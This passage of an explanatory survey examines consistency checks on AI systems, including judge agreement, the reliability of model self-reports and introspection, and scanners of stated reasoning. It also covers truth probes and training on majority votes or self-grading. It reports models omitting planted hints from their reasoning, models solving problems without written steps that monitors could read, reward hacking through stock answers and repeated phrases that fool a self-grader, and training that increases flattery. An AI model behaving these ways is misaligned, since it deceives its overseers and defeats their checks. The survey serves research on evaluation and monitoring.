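The authors chose A only four times. If A were truly better in six comparisons, they could have been right in at most four of the six, or 67%, so under a 70% requirement A can be better in at most five. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 chose B ten times, so B can be better in at most 14, and the authors chose a tie three times, so there can be at most four true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so no answer key meets the requirement and the alarm goes off.

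Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also goes off at 50%, and the longer paper says it does so at anything above 46%. The vote counts do not support either figure. If the authors' votes were the correct key, the authors would be perfect, and GPT-4 would be right on three of four wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all three ties, which is more than half of each. With these votes the alarm goes off only above two thirds. A key with 6 wins for A, 15 for B and 4 ties would let both judges reach two thirds on every type. (The papers sometimes swap the two judges' names, which does not affect the argument.)

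The alarm doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the same votes fit either possibility. If the authors' votes are correct, GPT-4 is the weaker judge, but if GPT-4's votes are correct, the authors found only three of ten ties.

The alarm can also fail to go off when both judges are poor. The majority vote of human experts serves as a rough answer key for these comparisons. The experts preferred A in 4 cases and B in 14, and called 7 a tie. By that key, GPT-4 was right on only one of the four wins for A, and the authors were right on only one of the seven ties. Each judge's accuracy was therefore well below 50% on one type of verdict, but an alarm set to 50% would not have gone off.

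The alarm misses errors that both judges make. The judges disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, which proves that at least 9 verdicts were wrong, but 21 were wrong according to the experts' vote. On at least five of the 16 comparisons where the judges agreed, both were wrong. If two judges agree on everything, the alarm can't rule out any level of accuracy, because their shared votes might all be correct. For example, two judges that always prefer the longer answer would never set it off.

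Using only the totals loses further information. Suppose two judges each vote for A ten times and for a tie ten times, but one votes for A whenever the other votes for a tie. Their totals are identical, so the simple alarm does not go off, although they never agree and cannot both be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests a stronger version that uses the paired votes. It would not help at 50% in the MT-Bench example, because even with the paired votes there is an answer key that both judges could satisfy.

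When the alarm goes off, the result is certain only if every comparison has a right answer. Human experts agree on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and some of the rest may be matters of taste. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the test itself may then be at fault. A user who suspects a proposed answer key can add it as another judge, but if the alarm then goes off, the user can't tell from the alarm whether the key or the judges are wrong.

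*Who can we trust?* (2026) tries to use disagreement within a jury of model judges to estimate how reliable each judge's comparisons are. This can separate a careless judge from careful ones, which the alarm cannot do. But without known answers, the estimates depend on how consistent the judges' comparisons are with one another. If four of five judges favour long answers, the fifth may look unreliable.

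## Consistency of what models say about themselves

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own beliefs, preferences, reasoning or internal states. Outsiders can read the text that a reward label judges, but they may have nothing to compare a self-report with. Some self-reports are easy to check. Developers know whether their model has internet access, and a tester can compare how often a model refuses a request with how often it predicted it would. But nobody knows how to check whether a model's report of pain is true. A question such as "What is your favourite colour?" may have no correct answer, if nothing in the model corresponds to a favourite.

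Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, cite a survey that asked consciousness scientists whether machines could be conscious, now or in the future. More than two thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes", and only 3% ruled it out. Some philosophers deny that consciousness in the usual sense exists, and others think that only living organisms can have it. Perez and Long accept that no self-report from an AI system could be informative to people who hold either view.

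### What contradictory reports show

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Can you feel pain?" and "yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?", an example from Perez and Long. The argument that the two answers should agree has three premises:

1. The model has a state that stays the same from one question to the next.
2. Both questions ask about that state, and the model understands them.
3. Its answers track the state, so a different state would have produced different answers.

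If all three premises are true, the answers agree. Contradictory answers therefore show that at least one premise is false, but not which one. The model may have no stable state, may have misread a question, or may be repeating phrases from human writing. It may also be lying, but a tester would need evidence that the model had the right answer available and gave another to show that.

Contradictory answers also don't show that the state is absent. Perez and Long imagine a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot probably feels pain, but we would have to learn that from something other than its words. A model's contradictory reports might both be true if its state depends on the context, such as whether it is imitating a calculator or writing a poem.

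Agreement is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a fixed answer. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models. The description is correct, but the model would give it without examining anything inside itself.

Testers have at least six constraints to choose from:

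| Constraint | Strength | How a model can pass without an accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded question gets the same answer | Soft, since the meaning may have changed | It repeats a learned answer |
| A reversed question gets the opposite answer | Harder, if the two statements really are opposites | It repeats a learned answer |
| A stated preference matches actual choices | Soft, since choices depend on details that the statement leaves out | It still has the statement in view when it chooses |
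| Predicted behaviour matches behaviour | Nearly hard, if the conditions are the same | It knows how models usually behave |
| Stated reasoning leads to the final answer | Soft, since reasoning can be brief or change direction | It writes reasoning to fit an answer it has already settled on |
| An answer passes the model's own later grading | Nearly hard, if the criterion is clear | It approves everything, or makes the same mistake twice |

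Reversing a question catches a common fault that rewording it misses. A model that tends to agree with its user will answer "yes" to both "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?". If the tester only rewords the first question, the model will answer "yes" every time and appear consistent.

### Training models on questions with known answers

Perez and Long consider current models' self-reports unreliable because the training text is full of people describing their pain and desires, and because developers may reward or penalise particular answers about consciousness. They propose training a model on questions about itself that have known answers, such as which kinds of input it accepts, how accurate it is on a topic, or how it would answer some other question. The known answers serve as trusted quantities. They hope the model learns to examine its own states and then applies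 the skill to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The researchers would leave whole categories of question out of training and test whether the model answers them correctly. They would also train a control model on similar questions that need no introspection, such as asking for the average score on a school test instead of the model's own score. If the first model reports having desires in 30% of trials and the control does so in 10%, the ratio of 3 suggests that introspection made such reports more likely.

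Perez and Long treat consistency as a minimum requirement. They would also compare versions of the model that differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the training examples. They would test how easily counterevidence changes a report, because an argument does not convince a person with a stubbed toe that they feel no pain. They would also look inside the model for a state that could plausibly be the one it reports.

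Perez and Long raise most of the objections themselves. One is that training may create the state it was meant to reveal. If developers reward a companion chatbot both for being truthful and for saying that it has preferences, it can satisfy both only by having preferences. They reply that some inferences still hold. If training could only have added the state, a trained model's continued denial is evidence that the original model lacked it too. Another objection is that a model might falsely claim to suffer because the claim gets people to help it with a task.

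The method's main weakness is that it trains models on questions with checkable answers and then relies on their answers to questions that can't be checked. A model could learn to report its accuracy and inputs correctly but still base its answers about pain on human text, and testing couldn't reveal this because there are no held-out questions about pain with known answers. Resistance to counterevidence isn't conclusive either, since a model thoroughly trained to follow a script would also resist it. Perez and Long say they are not confident the method can work, and they present it as a set of experiments to try.

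### What personality tests can and cannot catch

Psychologists have dealt with unreliable self-reports for much longer. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental health, and its 1989 revision has 567 statements to mark true or false. Its inconsistency scales compare answers to pairs of statements that mean nearly the same or nearly the opposite, such as "I sleep well" and "I lie awake most nights" (an invented example). Someone who answers at random will contradict themselves on about half of the pairs. Someone who marks everything true will contradict themselves on every opposite pair but no similar pair, so a separate scale uses only opposite pairs.

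A patient who wants to hide insomnia marks the first statement true and the second false, and passes the consistency check. The MMPI uses other scales to look for this kind of false presentation. One counts how often the patient denies small faults that nearly everyone has. This works because psychologists can compare the patient's answers with what they know about how people in general answer. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an honest language model would answer.

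*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that a model's description of itself can be consistent and still be far from its behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits that matter in AI models, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. About half of the direct statements were reversed, so that agreeing meant having less of the habit. The answers fell into five traits. Every trait scored at least 0.93 on a standard measure of how well the answers within a trait agree, where 1 is perfect.

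The models also answered ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low correlation, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For caution, the trait with the most reliable ratings, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Only wordiness showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, which may be due to chance because there were only 25 models.

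Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match that description. Comparing answers across question formats would have given some warning of this mismatch. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (an average correlation of −0.07). Answers within a single format were almost perfectly consistent because the same self-description could produce all of them.

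Model judges were a poor substitute for the human raters. Models' self-reports of how well they adapt to the user correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant, but it suggests that judges and self-reports may share a bias that people don't have.

### Comparing reports with behaviour

Behaviour can serve as a trusted quantity only if the model does not adjust it to fit its self-report. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by asking 11 models how they intended to act in a specific task and then giving them the task. One task was a gambling game that measured how carefully the models turned over cards. The others measured honesty about confidence, giving in to a group's wrong answer, and stereotyped associations.

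When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, reported intentions or attitudes predicted behaviour in three of the tasks about as well as they do in people. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving in to the group and 0.22 for the card game, or 0.40 overall. General personality questions predicted almost nothing. For stereotypes the correlation was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch for stereotypes, because people show one too.

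When self-reports and behavioural tests took place in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for giving in to the group but survived for stereotypes and honesty. Repeating the behavioural tests helps explain why. A model's stereotyped associations were almost the same in every conversation and its honesty was partly stable, but its tendency to give in was not stable at all, so no self-report could have predicted it. The agreement within one conversation probably came from the model reading its own earlier answers, as can happen with related forecasts.

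Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models detailed personas, which made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next but did not make their behaviour match those reports. A tester who looked only at the reports would have counted this as an improvement.

A model may also predict its own behaviour correctly from general knowledge. Most chatbots refuse to help build a bomb, so a model can predict its own refusal without examining itself. Researchers therefore test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same examples of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two such comparisons. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to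 sentences, and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

### Comparing reports with measured internal states

Researchers can also create an internal state and ask the model about it. In *concept injection*, which Lindsey used, they add the pattern of activity that represents a concept to the model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything unusual. They know the right answer because they chose the concept. According to the summary in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a large model sometimes reported that something had happened and occasionally named the concept, and there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

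A correct report may not involve self-examination. If an injected pattern for "love" makes the model more likely to write "love", the word can appear whether or not the model has detected anything about its own state. To address this, *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the injection before asking the question and has the model answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list of concepts. The models' answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect (0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts).

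It is less clear what the models detect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that models cannot reliably tell an injection from a change to their input, so they may only be noticing that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires that the report be accurate, that the state cause the report, that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output, and that the model represent the state as its own. The last condition is the hardest to test.

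States that arise in ordinary conversation are harder to verify because nobody put them there. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured them with *probes*, formulas that estimate a quality such as happiness from a model's internal activity. They followed eight models through 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9.

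The models' self-ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Over a conversation, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for them fell. Even among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for a reading taken just after the question.

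The question itself moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. This breaks the premise that asking leaves the state unchanged. Rewording the question would not reveal the problem, because two versions could change the state in the same way and get matching answers.

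However, when Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity in the direction that a probe measures, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings did depend partly on that activity. But a rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32, and chance would give about 8. The probes may also partly measure the tone of the text instead of a state. Larger models' ratings were no closer to the state before the question, but the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

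### Several orderings in one model

A model's preferences could reflect one stable state or several. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. They compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings.

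If a model has one ranking and its choices vary only through independent noise, its choices must obey a stricter form of transitivity. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance allows, and the violations remained with fixed wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

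The researchers then fitted a model in which each choice follows one of up to five rankings, picked at random with fixed probabilities. Each ranking is transitive, but together they can produce cycles, as the three annotators with different rankings did in the previous section. In most cases the model predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

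This fits the idea that a model has learned several sets of values from different people, but the factual tasks show that several orderings can also reflect confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Only one order of the cities is correct, so these rankings can't all be right about Denver.

Multiple rankings also don't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough to describe the choices about the runaway car, even though those choices broke the stricter rule. One possible reason is noise that affects several comparisons at once, which the researchers say their method cannot distinguish from multiple rankings. The researchers also haven't confirmed the rankings by looking inside the models. Two contradictory preferences may each be part of a consistent pattern, and a tester who asks only once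 will see only one of them.

### Models that grade their own answers

The last two constraints apply to a model's work as well as to its states. Many automated systems have a model write an answer and then check it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often the two steps agree. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and later answers the rewritten question. If it picks another option, it made a mistake in either rewriting or answering the question.

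They ran 3,951 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts, and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Models almost always recognised their own lists of wrong attributes (0.91), but when they had to write a correct answer with an incomplete justification, they did no better than chance at later recognising it as such.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' agreement scores with how often they repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, whereas the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Among models with equal accuracy on medical exam questions, an agreement score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The evidence is thin, since it rests on differences among ten models (p = 0.036). Within a single model, agreement on a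 concept did not predict mistakes on it.

Lenient grading could explain the pattern. A model that approves whatever it has written scores well on many of the tests and would also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. This explanation fits the finding that the link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped the test that used incomplete justifications. They acknowledge that they have not fully separated a habit of approving from real consistency.

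### Stated reasoning and the final answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, July 2026) presents a scanner that checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look for six faults: reasoning that is missing, too thin, incoherent or self-contradictory, that reaches a different conclusion from the answer, or that raises points the answer ignores.

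Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts. Most of the faulty ones were altered versions of real transcripts. The scanner found 71% of the faults, and 96% of its alarms were correct, but it missed all five cases of self-contradictory reasoning. It flagged none of the 15 consistent transcripts, though with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 18%.

The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of three models' answers in existing safety tests, depending on the model and the questions. On open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, it flagged about 1% of answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation. The highest rate, 26%, was for Gemini on questions about which stage of training or use a text belonged to.

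In one case, Gemini concluded in its reasoning that a piece of code came from an evaluation, but answered that it came from training data. Most flags were for missing or thin reasoning rather than direct conflicts like this one, and Gemini's reasoning would look thin in any case because it supplies only a summary. Some flags are also debatable. The scanner marked one gpt-oss-120b response as inconsistent because it lacked general remarks about ethics, but the model had only considered adding them before deciding on "a brief refusal", which it gave. The high rates are therefore better evidence that the written reasoning is uninformative than that the models contradict themselves.

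A transcript that passes a consistency check may still hide the real reason for an answer. If a prompt hints that the answer is C, a model can choose C because of the hint and then write an argument for C that never mentions it. Santano cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models that used planted hints said so in fewer than 20% of cases. The researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the hints. A scanner with only the transcript would find an argument for C followed by the answer C.

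The check also depends on the model writing its reasoning down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model solves a problem this way, a scanner has no written steps to compare with the answer.

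## Searching and training for consistency

A check can lose its value once people select for results that pass it. Suppose 100 clerks each keep a ledger, 10 of the ledgers contain a mistake, and a balance check catches 8 of those 10. Of the 92 ledgers that pass, 90 are correct. If the firm then pays a bonus for balanced books, and the 8 clerks whose ledgers failed invent entries to close the gaps, all 100 ledgers pass. Ten are still wrong, so passing no longer helps distinguish correct ledgers from wrong ones.

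AI developers select for consistency in two ways. Some leave the model unchanged and search for a set of answers, or a pattern inside the model, that satisfies the constraints. This search may produce wrong answers, because many wrong sets of answers also satisfy the constraints. Others train the model by rewarding it when its answers agree. Training changes the model, so even if consistent answers were usually right before training, they may not be afterwards.

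### Looking for the truth inside a model

A language model may repeat a common misconception even though its internal activity contains the information needed to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract that information without using known answers, through a method called *contrast-consistent search*. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the model's internal activity on each as a list of numbers. They then subtract the average "Yes" list from every "Yes" list, and the average "No" list from every "No" list, so that the final word alone does not separate the two groups.

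They then fit a probe that turns each list into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "No" text, the fitting minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the squared residual of the negation rule. This term is zero for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The penalty is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for a pair of 0.9 and 0.1.

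Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the questions. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted to known answers. When they tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, its direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

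The penalty stays the same if the probe's "true" and "false" are swapped, so the method does not determine which is which. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the ambiguity is much wider, because a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not. It would then answer "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats fish?". For every question the two numbers add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the penalty is zero. With 20 questions, more than a million sets of answers (2²⁰) have a penalty of zero, and only one of them is right.

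They also prove that reversing an existing probe's answers to any chosen questions does not change the penalty, once they correct a slight asymmetry in the second term. The engineers would call each reversal an undetectable error.

These proofs about the penalty do not show which property a probe will pick up in practice, since a simple probe can find only properties that the model's activity represents prominently enough. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe could previously classify as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, it instead identified the added word perfectly.

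A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, described in the prompt as an expert. The probe then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. In its worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the final text, yet nearly half of the probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given.

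The negation rule also seems to contribute little to the method's success. Farquhar and colleagues compared the probe with a standard technique that ignores the rule and finds the direction in which the two texts' activity differs most, and the two gave similar answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that once subtracting the averages has removed the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge, which need not be true.

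Adding rules about "and" and "or" would rule out the animal property, but not the beliefs of a character with coherent opinions. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be logically consistent. Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be only a few such candidates, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Even with a short list, researchers could not use consistency to choose between the candidates if all of them were consistent.

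### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels instead of a pattern of internal activity. Given a pile of unmarked solutions to maths problems, their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for "true" and "false" labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels is

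U = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each is easy to guess from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to guess, so the method counts a contradiction when two different answers to one problem are both labelled "true". As stated, that rule still allows every label to be "false", so avoiding this outcome must depend on how the search proceeds.

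The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

This method worked as well as training on the correct labels for maths solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which chatbot answer was more helpful and harmless. Another test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%. Wen and colleagues initially doubted their results, so they reran the experiments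 on files without any labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model.

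The method fails when nothing the model has learned favours the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and this failure. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours, and proves that optimising coherence works when the model closely approximates the process that produced the data.

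The poems test a concept that the model could not have guessed. The harder case for a user is when the model represents the truth less prominently than a rival, such as a popular belief. Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions have popular wrong answers, are some evidence that the method can handle this case. Labels from Llama 3 70B worked about as well there as the correct ones, while those from the 8B version did somewhat worse. But the researchers could confirm this only because they had the answers. On a question nobody can answer, a coherent set of labels could follow either the truth or the rival belief.

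### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest way to train for consistency is to have the model answer each question several times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but in eight attempts the model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Training makes answers with above-average reward for that problem more likely and those with below-average reward less likely, so here it makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely.

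| Answer | Times given | Reward minus average, majority vote | Reward minus average, true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

Majority voting makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. If this continues until all eight answers are 12, the disagreement disappears and accuracy on the problem falls from 25% to zero.

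Even so, majority-vote training often works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using 32 answers to each problem. On two sets of maths problems, the model's best accuracy on new problems was about double its accuracy before training, and roughly matched what it reached when trained with true answers.

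On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that gives one answer to everything gets the highest possible reward, because its answers always match. At 16 problems a step, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had gone through the set once. The same collapse happened on an easier set, but only after more than two passes.

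A similar collapse occurs when a model grades its own work. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses as its reward the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model answers "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both the model being trained and the evaluator. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on true answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repeated final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the evaluator to answer "Yes" whether or not the answer was right.

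### Why wrong votes can still train well

The example with eight answers makes the early gains puzzling, because for any one problem a vote can only reinforce the most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) explains the gains by looking at many problems together. All problems share the same model parameters, and each training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of problems. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem.

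What matters, then, is whether the wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction. If B changes have a typical size s, and ρ measures how far they point the same way, the squared length of their sum is

B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

A hundred changes of size 1 add up to a length of 10 if their directions are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 100 if they all share the same direction (ρ = 1). The useful changes from correct votes share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh the changes from wrong votes when those are unrelated to each other.

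Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the average direction of a training step under different rewards with its direction under true answers. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. On one model, majority voting scored 0.997. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the score at 1, within the margin of error. Flipping 20% by a single rule that favoured short answers over long ones lowered it to 0.287. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.129, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers.

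This also explains how training can correct a wrong majority. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a test set it had not trained on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

The explanation fits the early gains better than the later results. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 77.2% of the full test set when the model trained on votes and 84.5% when it trained on true answers, up from 74.7% at the start. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when training returns to the same problems until the errors build up. The DAPO collapse began before any second pass through the problems, so repetition can't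 be the whole cause. But a habit of giving one stock answer fits their account, because it pushes the model in the same direction on every problem.

### The case for training on consistency

In *Position* (August 2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Some faults can't be seen in any single answer. If a model praises an essay when the user says they like it and criticises the same essay when the user says they don't, each reply may look reasonable, and only comparing them shows that the model is following the user's opinion. They propose a general training objective that gives 0 when a group of answers satisfies the required relation and −1 when it does not. This objective has the same form as the relations P and Q that Fluri and colleagues use for testing. The paper's main practical argument is that developers can often state how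 two answers should be related even when they can't say what either answer should be.

They accept that a model could satisfy such an objective with useless answers, for instance by being too cautious to ever contradict itself. They therefore want developers to combine it with ordinary training on correct or helpful answers, or to limit how far the model's behaviour can change. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to flatter users. If a model already agrees with the user in most conversations, the easiest way to make it consistent may be to make it agree in all of them.

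The combined objective is much easier to justify than consistency alone. A model that gives the same answer to every question would lose more on the ordinary training than it gained on consistency, if the ordinary training covers enough questions. For questions where nobody can supply correct answers, this protection depends on how well the ordinary training generalizes to them.

### What exploration cannot correct

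Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding *exploration*, for example with a bonus for rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang calculate how large this bonus has to be. Suppose seven of eight answers agree and one differs. The vote gives the seven a lead of 1. A bonus equal to the negative logarithm of an answer's share gives the differing answer a lead of ln 8 − ln(8/7) = ln 7, or about 1.95. The bonus therefore outweighs the vote if its weight is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.514. In their experiments, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6. It was two to four times higher when they added the bonus after rescaling the rewards instead of before.

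However, they prove that exploration cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one if it treats all answers alike. The proof covers one problem on its own and assumes that training changes the probabilities smoothly. For 15 to overtake 12, the two would first have to become equally likely. A method that treats all answers alike would then change both by the same amount, so they would stay equal. Under smooth change, two probabilities that start out different can never reach a point where they would stay equal, so 12 stays ahead of 15 however large the bonus is.

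An exploration bonus can still keep the right answer among a model's samples. Hwang and Hwang trained a small maths model on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. With the bonus, at least one of 32 answers was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But a single answer was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it. A separate model then graded the reasoning and picked the best of 32 answers. Its picks were right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% of the time when it picked from the untrained model's answers.

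The proof doesn't contradict the 13 corrected majorities, because those corrections came from training on other problems. Exploring the problem itself provides no information about which answer is right.

### Rules kept out of training

Developers can train a model on some consistency constraints and test it on others to detect whether it has learned to satisfy particular rules without becoming more coherent in general. For example, a model that answers 12 to every maths problem passes any test that repeats or rewords a question, but fails a test that doubles every price in a shopping problem and checks whether the total doubles.

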